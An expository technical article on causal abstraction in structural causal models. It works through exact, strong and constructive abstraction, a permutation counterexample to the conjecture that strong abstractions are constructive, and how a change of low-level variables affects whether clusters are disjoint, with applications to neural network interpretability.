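# Disjoint variable clusters in causal abstraction and their dependence on the choice of low-level variables

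## Causal models, interventions and maps between levels

Causal abstraction is the study of when a simple causal model and a detailed one describe the same system. The detailed model contains low-level variables, and the simple one contains high-level variables that summarise them. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a litre of gas, which holds about 10²² particles. Someone who only wants to reason about temperature and pressure would not track each particle. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) mentions elections, which a political scientist can study voter by voter or in terms of groups such as midwestern blue-collar workers. Much recent work concerns artificial neural networks.

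One common definition, constructive abstraction, requires each high-level variable to depend on its own cluster of low-level variables, with no overlap between clusters. Somebody has to choose the low-level variables first, which makes it less clear how much we learn about a system from whether it meets this requirement.

### A small circuit

A deterministic causal model consists of a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the variables it depends on. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines the model without the arrows of the usual diagrams, which follow from the mechanisms. One variable is a parent of another if some change in it, with all else held fixed, changes what the other's mechanism returns. Many treatments add probabilities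 to represent influences from outside the model. Geiger and colleagues leave them out because they are interested in networks that compute deterministically.

A lamp over a staircase has a switch at each end of the stairs and is lit when exactly one switch is up. This can be modelled with five variables, each taking the value 0 or 1. The inputs A and B give the switch positions. There are two intermediate variables: P is 1 when both switches are up, and Q is 1 when at least one is up. The output Y represents the lamp and is 1 when P and Q differ.

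| A | B | P (both up) | Q (at least one up) | Y (lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and B have no parents, so their mechanisms are constants, here 0, and to give the circuit another input is to override those constants. A setting of all five variables that satisfies every mechanism at once is a solution of the model. Nothing in this circuit feeds back into its own causes, so there is exactly one solution for each input, and one finds it by running the circuit forward. (Models with loops can have several solutions, or none.)

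A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Suppose A is 1 and B is 0, so that P is 0, Q is 1 and the lamp is on. If P is then held at 1, Q still follows the switches and stays at 1, so Y compares 1 with 1 and the lamp goes out. The switches have not moved, so P is 1 while B is 0, which never happens in the undisturbed circuit. By cutting P off from its usual causes, the intervention separates the effect of P from the effects of everything that normally accompanies it.

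An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose values come from another run. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the circuit on the source, record the value of the chosen variable, then run the circuit on the base with that variable held at the recorded value. With base (1, 0), source (1, 1) and P as the chosen variable, the source run gives P = 1, so the lamp is off at the end of the base run, as before.

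The restriction to values from real runs starts to matter when an experimenter sets several variables together. In the table, P and Q jointly take the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), but never (1, 0). An experimenter can impose (1, 0) directly, but no single source input produces it. Two source inputs can produce it together, with P taken from the input (1, 1) and Q from the input (0, 0). Geiger and colleagues' definition allows this because each set of variables can have a separate source.

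### Neural networks as causal models

This definition applies to a neural network almost unchanged. The variables are the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and each mechanism is the arithmetic that produces one activation from earlier ones. A layer is a group of activations that the network computes together from the group before it. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer in which the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer reads from the same vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

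Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe a hard intervention on a network as fixing the activations of some neurons to chosen values during a run and letting the rest of the network operate as usual. This is much easier to do in a network than in most systems that scientists study. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or change the small-scale variables with perfect precision.

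The complete low-level causal model of a network is therefore available from the start, but a human reader can learn very little from a list of weights and activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal mechanisms. A high-level causal model is one form such an explanation can take.

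In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a network by hand to show how the two levels fit together. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four neurons, and an output. The network determines whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The first two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs of the first pair. If the inputs are equal, both neurons are 0. If they differ, one neuron is positive, and which one depends on which input is larger. A zero in one neuron is therefore not enough to show whether the pair matches. The next two neurons do the same for the second pair. A person explaining the network would want one variable for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches", each of which corresponds to two neurons.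 Interchange interventions, often called activation patching, are a standard tool for testing such an explanation on trained networks.

### Two maps and one condition

The definitions use a pair of maps to specify when a high-level model is right about a low-level one. In the staircase example, a high-level model that ignores the individual wires could use just three variables: N, the number of switches that are up; M, the number of intermediate variables that are at 1; and the lamp Y. N and M range over 0, 1 and 2. M copies N, and Y is 1 when M is exactly 1. Like the switches, N has the constant 0 as its default.

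The state map, written τ, takes each complete setting of the low-level variables to a complete setting of the high-level ones. Here it is

τ(a, b, p, q, y) = (a + b, p + q, y).

The intervention map ω takes low-level interventions to high-level ones. Setting P and Q to p and q becomes setting M to p + q. Setting the switches to a and b becomes setting N to a + b, and an intervention on the lamp stays the same.

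Write L for the low-level model and H for the high-level one, and let Solve(L, i) stand for the solution of L under the intervention i. H is an exact transformation of L, a notion due to Rubenstein and colleagues, if

τ(Solve(L, i)) = Solve(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i on the list that L permits. Beckers and Halpern explain the condition as two routes from the low level to the high level that must end in the same place. On one route you intervene in the detailed model, let it run, and summarise the outcome with τ. On the other you first carry the intervention up with ω and then run the simple model. If the routes always meet, a person can reason with the simple model alone and never be wrong about what an intervention would do to the quantities it contains.

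Suppose an intervention sets A = 1, B = 0, P = 1 and Q = 1. In the circuit, P and Q are equal, so the lamp is off and the full state is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), which τ maps to N = 1, M = 2, Y = 0. ω maps the intervention itself to N = 1, M = 2. In the high-level model, the lamp is off because M is not 1, so the state is again N = 1, M = 2, Y = 0. The two models therefore agree on a case where the lamp is off, although having one switch up would normally turn it on.

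P + Q equals A + B for any switch positions, so M can copy N. P and Q differ exactly when their sum is 1, so Y can depend on M alone. The models therefore agree under every intervention that sets both switches or neither, both P and Q or neither, and the lamp or not. There are 75 such interventions, including the one that changes nothing, and ω maps them to the 48 possible interventions on the high-level model.

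Setting P by itself is not, and cannot be, among the 75. Rubenstein and colleagues require the intervention map to cover every high-level intervention on the list, so that each has at least one low-level intervention that carries it out. The map must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention consists of another plus further settings, the same must hold of their high-level counterparts.

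Suppose we add "set P to 1" to the list of interventions. With both switches down, Q is 0, so M is 1 while N is 0. The high-level model can reach that state only if an intervention sets M to 1, so the counterpart of the new intervention must include M = 1. If we extend the intervention by putting switch A up and leaving B down, Q becomes 1 and M becomes 2. But the counterpart of the longer intervention must keep M = 1, because the map has to preserve the order of interventions, so the two models disagree about M. Without the order requirement, we could give each intervention whatever counterpart fit, but then adding a step to the low-level intervention would mean undoing a step in the high-level one.

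The claim that a model is an exact transformation therefore includes the list of permitted interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues say their own worked examples would fail if the list were larger. Beckers and Halpern have the same limitation in their example of an election with 99 voters, where the high-level model keeps only the vote totals of three groups of 33. Their low-level model permits interventions only on the two campaign advertisements, because making voter 3 vote in favour has no obvious high-level counterpart.

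A sum can fail as a summary even when the interventions are ordinary. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran trials of diets that changed it. Some trials found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found a decrease. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute this conflict to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease according to the consensus they cite, so two diets can raise the total equally but change the risk in different directions. No mechanism that takes only the total as input can match both diets. In the staircase example, the sum of P and Q works because they affect the lamp only through how many of them are at 1.

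The condition given here is for deterministic models. Rubenstein and colleagues stated theirs for probabilistic models, where the two routes must end in the same distribution over high-level states. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), the original definition does not require τ to reach every high-level state, while later work by Geiger and others does.

Beckers and Halpern raise a more serious objection, that exact transformation is far too permissive. Either a well-chosen distribution or an intervention map chosen independently of the state map can hide the difference between two models that most people would call dissimilar. They respond with a series of stricter definitions, ending in constructive abstraction, which they expect to be the most useful in practice.

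*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) also proposes such maps for relating a person's concepts to an AI's internal variables. It treats human-interpretable concepts as the high-level model and the coordinates of a learned representation as the low-level one.

All of this takes the low-level variables as given. In the staircase example, the choice of these variables seems obvious, and the high-level variables depend on separate groups of them. N depends on the switches A and B, and M depends on P and Q. But a meter could replace P with a variable R that is 1 when P and B differ and 0 otherwise. R and B together determine P, so the new record contains exactly as much information as the old one. N still depends on A and B, but M now depends on R, B and Q, so B belongs to both groups.

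Physics allows the same freedom in choosing variables. Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* treats two descriptions of a fluid as equivalent in content. One lists the position and momentum of every particle, and the other gives the density of mass and momentum at every point in space. Wentworth offered the pair as a problem for constructive abstraction, but later withdrew it after finding that the step from particles to a fluid model does not meet even the weaker definition on which constructive abstraction builds. The lamp behaves the same whichever variables the meter records. If its clusters are disjoint in one record and overlap in another, a condition on clusters may depend on the variables chosen to describe the state, and it is an open question how much of the condition concerns the lamp itself.

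## The requirement that clusters be disjoint

Beckers and Halpern reach disjoint clusters in several steps, each of which excludes pairs of models that the previous definition wrongly accepted.

### From exact transformation to strong abstraction

The first problem is that a choice of probabilities can make unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. Suppose the only intervention allowed on either of two unrelated models changes nothing, and the outside influences on each model take one value with probability 1. Each model then always ends up in one particular state. Mapping every state of each model to the state the other always ends up in makes each an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require agreement under every probability distribution over the low-level model's outside influences.

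The intervention map can also hide differences between models. In another of their examples, two models both have variables X₁ and X₂ with values 0 and 1. In the first model X₂ copies X₁, and in the second the two variables are independent. Suppose we permit only interventions on X₁ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. If we match "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1" and map each state to itself, each model is a transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal link.

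To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map ω from the state map τ. An intervention x on some low-level variables leaves open every low-level state that contains those values. Write [x] for this set of states, and [y] for the high-level states that contain the setting y. Then

ω(x) = y if τ([x]) = [y],

and x has no counterpart if no such y exists. In the staircase circuit, setting P to 1 and Q to 0 leaves open all high-level states with M = 1, so its counterpart is M = 1. Setting P to 1 by itself leaves M at either 1 or 2. No setting of the high-level variables amounts to "1 or 2", so this intervention has no counterpart. The rule yields exactly the 75 interventions on the circuit's list.

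Under this definition, a high-level model is an abstraction of a low-level one if the two agree under the derived map and τ reaches every high-level state. Without the condition on τ, the high-level model could contain more detail than the low-level one. Someone could add a master switch on which every other variable depends, let the model behave arbitrarily when the switch is off, and choose a τ that maps only to states in which the switch is on. The comparison would then never test the model's behavior with the switch off.

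An abstraction can be limited to a conveniently short list of interventions. In a strong abstraction, every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, and the models must agree under every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The high-level model records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The 2,500 pixels in the upper left quarter belong to both halves, so the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500, and no intervention can set one count and leave the other completely open. Beckers and Halpern call this an abstraction, because an experimenter can set both counts together, but not a strong one. A single count of the black pixels in the two halves combined, with each pixel counted once, would give a strong abstraction.

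Another example is an object with mass m, velocity v and height h. The high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Velocity and height can still vary when the mass is fixed, so every pair of energies remains possible, and the rule treats fixing the mass as doing nothing. But if the object is moving and above the ground, doubling its mass doubles both energies. The models can agree only if nobody intervenes on the mass alone.

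In both examples, some low-level variable contributes to two high-level ones. This cannot happen in a constructive abstraction, which is a strong abstraction whose state map splits into separate maps, one per high-level variable, that act on disjoint clusters of low-level variables.

### Alignments

Geiger and colleagues define constructive abstraction through an alignment, which consists of a partition and a family of maps. The partition places every low-level variable in exactly one cell. Each high-level variable X has a non-empty cell Π_X. Low-level variables with no high-level counterpart go in a leftover cell Π_⊥, which may be empty. For each X, a map π_X takes settings of Π_X to values of X, and every value of X must come from at least one setting.

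An alignment determines both maps of an exact transformation. The state map applies each π_X to its own cell:

τ(v) = the setting in which each X has the value π_X(v restricted to Π_X).

The intervention map does the same for interventions that set one or more whole cells, and no other intervention has a counterpart. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation under these two maps. In the staircase example, the cells are {A, B}, {P, Q} and {Y}, with no variables left over.

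The restriction to whole cells departs from Beckers and Halpern. Suppose a high-level variable records whether exactly one of two switches is up. Setting switch A leaves both values of this variable possible, so their rule treats the intervention as having no effect on it, yet flipping A changes its value. Read literally, the rule excludes this variable. It also excludes averages of real-valued variables, because fixing one number leaves every average possible, though Beckers and Halpern clearly mean to include averages. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem because setting A alone is not one of the interventions they allow.

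They also prove that every alignment is a sequence of three operations. Marginalization drops the leftover variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Variable merge turns each remaining cell into a single variable whose values are the joint settings of the variables in that cell. Value merge then treats some of these values as the same.

One example is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three middle neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. If we drop the third neuron, the output must depend directly on x₁ and x₂. Merging the other two neurons gives one variable whose value is a pair of numbers. The last step reduces this pair to a single bit, which is 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and 0 otherwise. The output is then x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0.

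Geiger and colleagues present the result as a constructive abstraction, but the last step is correct only for runs without interventions. Suppose the network receives the input (3, 5) while the pair is fixed at (7, 0), the value it takes on the input (9, 2). The network outputs (7 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7.5, while the simple model outputs 3. Merging values is valid only when they have the same effects on everything computed later, as they do in the staircase circuit.

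### What disjointness provides

With disjoint clusters, an experimenter can set any high-level variable on its own, or any combination of them. To give X a value, the experimenter imposes a setting of X's cell that π_X maps to that value. The variables in other cells still follow their usual mechanisms, so any change in another high-level variable is a causal effect of the change in X. In the energy example, adding mass to raise the kinetic energy also raises the potential energy, but this is because both are calculated from mass, not because one energy affects the other.

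Disjointness also gives each high-level variable its own location in the network. A researcher who claims that a network represents whether two inputs match can point to particular neurons, and other researchers can test the claim by overwriting them. If two high-level variables share a neuron, overwriting it may change both, in which case the experiment can't separate their effects.

Disjoint clusters also help when the two models agree only approximately. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) includes a theorem that if the state map has disjoint clusters and the models satisfy a consistency condition, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a similar low-level model that the high-level model abstracts exactly. The approximation is then between the two low-level models, and the step up to the high-level model is exact.

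### The conjecture

*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) explicitly lists disjointness and strength as separate conditions in the definition of constructive abstraction. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that any strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions, which they do not specify. If they are right, disjointness is hardly an extra assumption, because it would follow from requiring that every high-level variable can be set and that the two models agree whenever this is done.

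Wentworth argued in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* that the conjecture was probably wrong. The first argument compares two descriptions of a fluid. In the Lagrangian description, which tracks particles, any two particles might collide, so each particle's variables can interact with those of every other. In the Eulerian description, which tracks densities, a variable interacts only with its neighbours in space and time. A fluid model can use clusters of neighbouring densities but not fixed clusters of particles, because particles move and the set contributing to the density at a point changes. Clusters of particle variables would have to depend on the values of those variables.

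Wentworth withdrew the example because the fluid model is not an abstraction of the particle model in Beckers and Halpern's sense. One obstacle, similar to the problem with the pixel counts, is that the number of particles is fixed, so setting the density in one place limits the possible densities elsewhere.

### A permutation as a low-level variable

Wentworth's replacement example, posted in the comments of *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, keeps clusters that depend on values but drops the physics. A system scrambles some variables, then computes a function of each. The order of the scrambling is also a low-level variable.

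In a three-variable version where the function only copies, three sensors give readings X₁, X₂ and X₃, and a computer stores them in memory slots S₁, S₂ and S₃. Another variable, σ, gives the order, where σ(i) is the number of the sensor whose reading goes into slot i. The mechanism for each slot is therefore Sᵢ = X_σ(i). Suppose the readings are 5, 8 and 2, and σ is (2, 3, 1).

| Slot | Sensor, according to σ | Stored value |
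|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 2 | 8 |
| S₂ | 3 | 2 |
| S₃ | 1 | 5 |

The high-level model contains the three readings and three records, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, where each record copies the reading with the same number. It has no counterpart of σ. The state map leaves the readings as they are and takes each Zᵢ from the slot that σ assigns to sensor i. Here Z₁ is 5, from S₃, Z₂ is 8, from S₁, and Z₃ is 2, from S₂.

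To set Z₂ to 6, an experimenter can fix σ at (1, 2, 3) and write 6 into S₂. The other two slots follow their mechanisms and take the values 5 and 2, so the records are (5, 6, 2), as in the high-level model. Any other order would also work, but the experimenter has to fix one. If σ is not fixed, writing 6 into a slot does not determine which record changes, so that intervention has no high-level counterpart. Setting σ alone moves the stored values between slots without changing any record, so it corresponds to doing nothing at the high level.

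This is a strong abstraction, but the clusters overlap as much as possible, because each of the three records depends on σ and on all three slots. One commenter on the post had tried to construct counterexamples and found that each either was not a strong abstraction or contained a causal loop, but the permutation example avoids both problems.

Beckers and Halpern call a model a constructive abstraction if any suitable state map exists, and Wentworth thought it unlikely that some other map would give disjoint clusters but did not rule it out. We can rule it out in the version with three sensors. Each record responds to a reading, and the slots are the only low-level variables that respond to anything, so three disjoint clusters would need one slot each. Any slot can contain any sensor's reading, depending on σ, and at most one cluster can include σ. At least two clusters would therefore have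 a slot but no variable that indicates which sensor its value came from. No map from such a cluster can follow one sensor's reading and ignore the others.

So the conjecture is false unless the unspecified technical conditions exclude cases like this one. It is hard to say whether such a condition would count as minor.

We can remove the overlap without changing the computer by describing its memory with different variables. Let T₁ be the value stored for sensor 1, whichever slot it is in, and define T₂ and T₃ in the same way. In the example, T is (5, 8, 2). The new variables lose no information, because T and σ determine the slots through Sᵢ = T_σ(i). Slot 1 contains T₂, which is 8, slot 2 contains T₃, which is 2, and slot 3 contains T₁, which is 5. Each record Zⱼ now depends only on Tⱼ, each reading has its own cluster as before, and σ goes into the leftover cell, so the clusters are disjoint.

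Changing the low-level variables changes which interventions count as setting a single variable. Setting T₂ to 6 while leaving σ unchanged means writing 6 into whichever slot currently belongs to sensor 2. This is not a hard intervention on the slots, because the slot to overwrite depends on σ.

### Linear models

The conjecture does hold for a class of linear models. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) studies models in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus a noise term, with state maps that are also weighted sums. It proves that in a strong abstraction between two such models, no low-level variable can have a non-zero weight in two high-level variables.

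To prove that clusters must be disjoint, suppose the high-level variables V and W share a low-level variable. The models have no loops, so at least one of V and W has no effect on the other; say V has no effect on W. To hold V constant, an experimenter must fix every low-level variable that has a weight in V, since V would vary with any that remained free. This includes the shared variable, and fixing it disturbs W. In the high-level model, however, setting V does not affect W, so the two models are inconsistent.

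The step from fixing the shared variable to disturbing W requires that effects do not cancel. Massidda and colleagues assume this both within the low-level model and in its combination with the state map. They also assume that the low-level model has no hidden common causes. The assumption about cancelling is essential to the argument, as a small example shows. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be independent noise terms, and let

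x₂ = e₂, x₁ = e₁ − x₂, x₃ = e₃ − x₂.

The variables V = x₁ + x₂ and W = x₂ + x₃ equal e₁ and e₃ respectively, and their clusters share x₂. An experimenter can still set V by fixing x₁ and x₂, and W stays at e₃ because x₃ offsets any change in x₂. If we record the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃ in place of x₁ and x₃, we keep all the information and the clusters become disjoint.

The permutation example also depends on two changes cancelling exactly. Changing σ moves the stored values to other slots, and it changes which slot the state map uses for each record.

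A low-level variable that has no weight in a high-level variable can still affect it by influencing its cluster. Massidda and colleagues use the term block for a cluster together with the variables that feed into it without passing through another cluster. Blocks can overlap even when clusters do not. If one unweighted variable feeds two clusters, its noise enters both high-level variables and correlates them, and nothing in the high-level model accounts for the correlation. If the high-level model must have no hidden common causes, the blocks must also be disjoint. One can then arrange the blocks in the same causal order as the high-level variables.

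Disjoint clusters are not sufficient for an abstraction. Massidda and colleagues also show that each low-level variable's effect on the next high-level variable must be proportional to its weight in the high-level variable it belongs to. Total cholesterol violates this condition because LDL and HDL have equal weights in it but opposite effects, and no choice of clusters for the other variables would fix that.

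### Whether the general conjecture is settled

As of early 2026, the conjecture had no general proof and no agreed list of technical conditions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* shows that constructive abstractions are strong, but this direction already follows from Beckers and Halpern's definition, which includes strength.

Englberger and Dhami (2025) say in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* that some strong abstractions are not constructive. In one of their examples, two low-level variables span a plane, and two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions in it that do not line up with the axes. In another, three concepts correspond to three directions in the same plane, which cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Englberger and Dhami allow interventions on each concept separately.

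These examples use a broader notion of intervention than the conjecture does. Beckers and Halpern define an intervention as setting individual low-level variables. Setting one of the two variables in the plane determines neither tilted concept, and setting both variables determines both concepts. No intervention sets only one concept, so the abstraction is not strong by the original definition. The permutation example is therefore better evidence against the conjecture, because its interventions are ordinary settings of slots and σ. In the example with two perpendicular concepts, the obstacle is the choice of axes. If the axes ran along the concepts, each concept would be a low-level variable that an experimenter could set by itself.

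## Changing the low-level variables

Rotating the axes of a plane to align with two concepts changes the numbers that describe each state of the system, but not the states themselves. Geiger and colleagues call such a change a bijective translation, which is a map T that pairs each complete setting of the old variables with exactly one complete setting of the new ones. No information is lost, and an inverse map, T⁻¹, recovers the old setting from the new one. The recoding that unscrambled the sensor readings was a bijective translation.

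New variables need mechanisms, and T determines what they must be. Write F(v) for the list of values that the old mechanisms return when they read the setting v. For a setting w of the new variables, the translated mechanisms return

F_T(w) = T(F(T⁻¹(w))).

To find the mechanism of a new variable, one converts the new values into old ones, applies the old mechanisms, converts the results into new values, and takes the entry for that variable.

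### Why every translation is exact

If v is a solution of the old model, then F(v) = v, so F_T(T(v)) = T(F(v)) = T(v), and T(v) is a solution of the new model. The same steps in reverse show that every solution of the new model is T(v) for some solution v of the old one.

An experimenter who holds some of the new variables at chosen values can also perform the same intervention in the old model. The experimenter takes the values that the old mechanisms return, translates them into the new variables, overwrites the chosen entries and translates the result back. This procedure defines replacement mechanisms for the old model, and their solutions again match those of the new model one for one. Every translation is therefore an exact transformation.

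The proof uses only the fact that T and T⁻¹ cancel, so it holds for a circuit, a brain or a network with random weights, and for any T, however contrived. Exactness therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of variables over another. Any such reason has to come from the clusters or from outside the definition.

### A conjunction in tilted coordinates

Geiger and colleagues illustrate translation with a small model that computes x₁ AND x₂ for two input bits. Between input and output it holds two real numbers, y₁ and y₂, which are the coordinates of the point (x₁, x₂) on axes tilted by 20 degrees:

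y₁ = x₁ cos 20° + x₂ sin 20°
y₂ = −x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°.

The output is 1 when a weighted sum of y₁ and y₂, with weights of about 1.28 and 0.60, equals 2. The weights undo the tilt, so the sum is x₁ + x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |

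No choice of disjoint clusters works for a high-level model with a separate intermediate variable for each bit. The variables y₁ and y₂ each take a different value for each of the four inputs, so one could read the first bit off y₁ alone and the second off y₂ alone. But the first bit is 1 both when y₁ is 0.94 and when it is 1.28, so the high-level model merges these two values. For any given y₂, at most one of them can bring the weighted sum to 2, so the output depends on a difference that the high-level model leaves out. The same happens if y₁ and y₂ swap roles.

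Rotating the two coordinates back by 20 degrees gives new variables r₁ and r₂. Their mechanisms are r₁ = x₁ and r₂ = x₂, and the output is 1 when r₁ + r₂ = 2. Each bit has its own variable, and the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the rotated model.

Suppose the input is (1, 1) and an experimenter sets r₁ to 0. The second bit stays at 1 and the output becomes 0. In the old variables, (y₁, y₂) changes from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94). The hard intervention on one new variable has replaced the mechanisms of both old variables, so that y₁ = x₂ sin 20° and y₂ = x₂ cos 20°.

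Overwriting y₁ alone disturbs both bits without setting either one. For example, if the input is (1, 1) and y₁ is replaced with 0.94, its value from a run on (1, 0), the rotated coordinates become about 0.68 and 0.88.

### Interventions that rewrite mechanisms

The right replacement for y₁ and y₂ depends on the mechanisms in force at the time, so no fixed pair of formulas will always work. Suppose the experimenter has already set r₂ to 0. Setting r₁ to 0 should then make both y₁ and y₂ equal 0. Using the formulas with x₂ would make the second bit depend on its input again, undoing the earlier intervention.

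Geiger and colleagues define an interventional as any operation that takes a model's mechanisms and returns others to replace them. A hard intervention is the special case that ignores the old mechanisms and returns constants.

Most interventionals are very different from setting a variable. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, X is a digit and Y records whether X is greater than 5. An interventional can negate Y's current mechanism. Applying it once makes Y record whether X is at most 5. Applying it again restores the original model, which setting a variable twice never does.

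The order of hard interventions doesn't matter when they target different variables, but when they target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier. An intervention algebra is a set of interventionals that combine in the same way as the hard interventions on some set of variables.

Decimal digits are a simple example. In a model whose variables are whole numbers, an operation can set one digit of a number. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 9 and the units digit to 0 gives 490 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 1 gives 412, the same result as setting it to 1 directly. The digits therefore behave as variables, although the model lists only whole numbers.

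Geiger and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, from operations to variables. They start with a collection of basic operations, grouped by which ones cancel each other, that combine only by the two rules. Any sequence of these operations can be simplified by dropping each operation that a later one cancels and putting the rest in a standard order. The resulting list has at most one operation from each group, so it has the same form as a hard intervention, which sets each variable to at most one value. Each group corresponds to a variable, and the operations in it correspond to that variable's values. Choosing a set of variables therefore amounts to choosing which operations on the system count as basic.

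The interventionals that a translation produces always form an intervention algebra, because they correspond one for one to hard interventions on the new variables.

### A conjunction with two equally good sets of variables

In the tilted example, the rotated variables seem to be the real ones, and the tilted ones seem only to obscure them. The choice can be much less clear with bits. Suppose a network stores its two input bits as x₁ and x₂ and outputs x₁ AND x₂. We can replace x₁ with a = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the bits differ, and keep x₂. We can still recover x₁, because x₁ = a XOR x₂. The output is 1 exactly when x₂ is 1 and the two bits agree, so its mechanism becomes x₂ AND NOT a.

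| x₁ | x₂ | a | x₁ AND x₂ | x₂ AND NOT a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the low-level variables are x₁ and x₂, a high-level model with one variable for each stored bit is a constructive abstraction. If the low-level variables are a and x₂, a high-level model with one variable for "the bits differ" and one for the second bit is a constructive abstraction. Each cluster contains a single variable in both cases. Neither high-level model is a constructive abstraction with the other's low-level variables, because neither a nor x₂ alone determines x₁, and neither x₁ nor x₂ alone determines a. The second description needs an extra arrow because a depends on both inputs, but the definition of constructive abstraction doesn't depend on the number of arrows.

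We can check an intervention on a with the input (1, 1), where a is 0 and the output is 1. Setting a to 1 leaves x₂ at 1 and changes the output to 0. This is correct because, in the old variables, the intervention makes x₁ the opposite of x₂, so x₁ becomes 0, and 0 AND 1 is 0. If the second input were 0, the same intervention would make x₁ equal to 1.

Zaghw and colleagues work through the same recoding in the opposite direction and find that setting x₁ to 0 becomes copying the current value of x₂ into a. Hard interventions on either set of variables look like state-dependent rules when described in the other set, so neither description has a special claim to the simple interventions.

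Intervening on x₂ can have different effects in the two sets, even though x₂ belongs to both. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and an experimenter sets x₂ to 1. If the other variable is x₁, it stays at 1 and the output is 1, but if the other variable is a, it stays at 1 and the output is 0. An intervention on one variable lets the other variables in the set follow their usual mechanisms, so its effect depends on which variables those are.

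### Counting the ways to choose variables

Causal inference usually starts from a given list of variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) objects that choosing these variables is already much of the inference, and gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. Garrabrant instead starts with only a set of states. A variable divides the states into groups, one for each of its values. A set of variables, each with at least two values, is a factorisation of the state space if every way of choosing one value per variable picks out exactly one state.

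The AND network's two stored bits have four joint states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The three ways to divide these states into two pairs are by x₁, by x₂ and by whether the bits differ. Any two of these divisions form a factorisation into two bits, so there are three such factorisations, including {x₁, x₂} and {a, x₂}. Treating the whole state as a single four-valued variable also counts as a factorisation, making four in total.

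Three bits can describe eight states in 840 ways. Each state needs a different three-bit label, and there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign the labels. Swapping 0 and 1 within a bit or reordering the bits gives the same set of variables, so this number is divided by 2³ × 3! = 48. *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021), an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the general formula, which also covers variables with more than two values. For eight states, the total is 1,681: the 840 sets of three bits, another 840 that pair a bit with a four-valued variable, and the single eight-valued variable. For sixteen states, there are about 54 billion sets of four bits.

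Garrabrant hopes that statistics might favour some factorisations over others. A symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green can also be described by its number and a contrived property, "bleen", which holds if the symbol is blue and 0 or green and 1. This is the XOR recoding again. If three quarters of the symbols are blue, three quarters of the 0s are bleen but only a quarter of the 1s are, so number and bleenness are correlated while number and colour are not. That seems a reason to regard colour as more basic than bleenness. But if all four combinations are equally likely, any two of the three properties are independent, and Garrabrant says the framework has no reasonable way to treat this case. An experimenter who feeds the AND network random bits creates the same situation.

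### Abstraction under translation

The definition of abstraction can include the freedom to choose the low-level variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard call a high-level model H an abstraction under translation of a low-level model L, relative to a class C of translations, if H is a constructive abstraction of T(L) for some T in C. The translation changes the variables, and the constructive abstraction then clusters them. Both steps are exact transformations, so their combination is too, though the low-level interventions it uses are in general interventionals.

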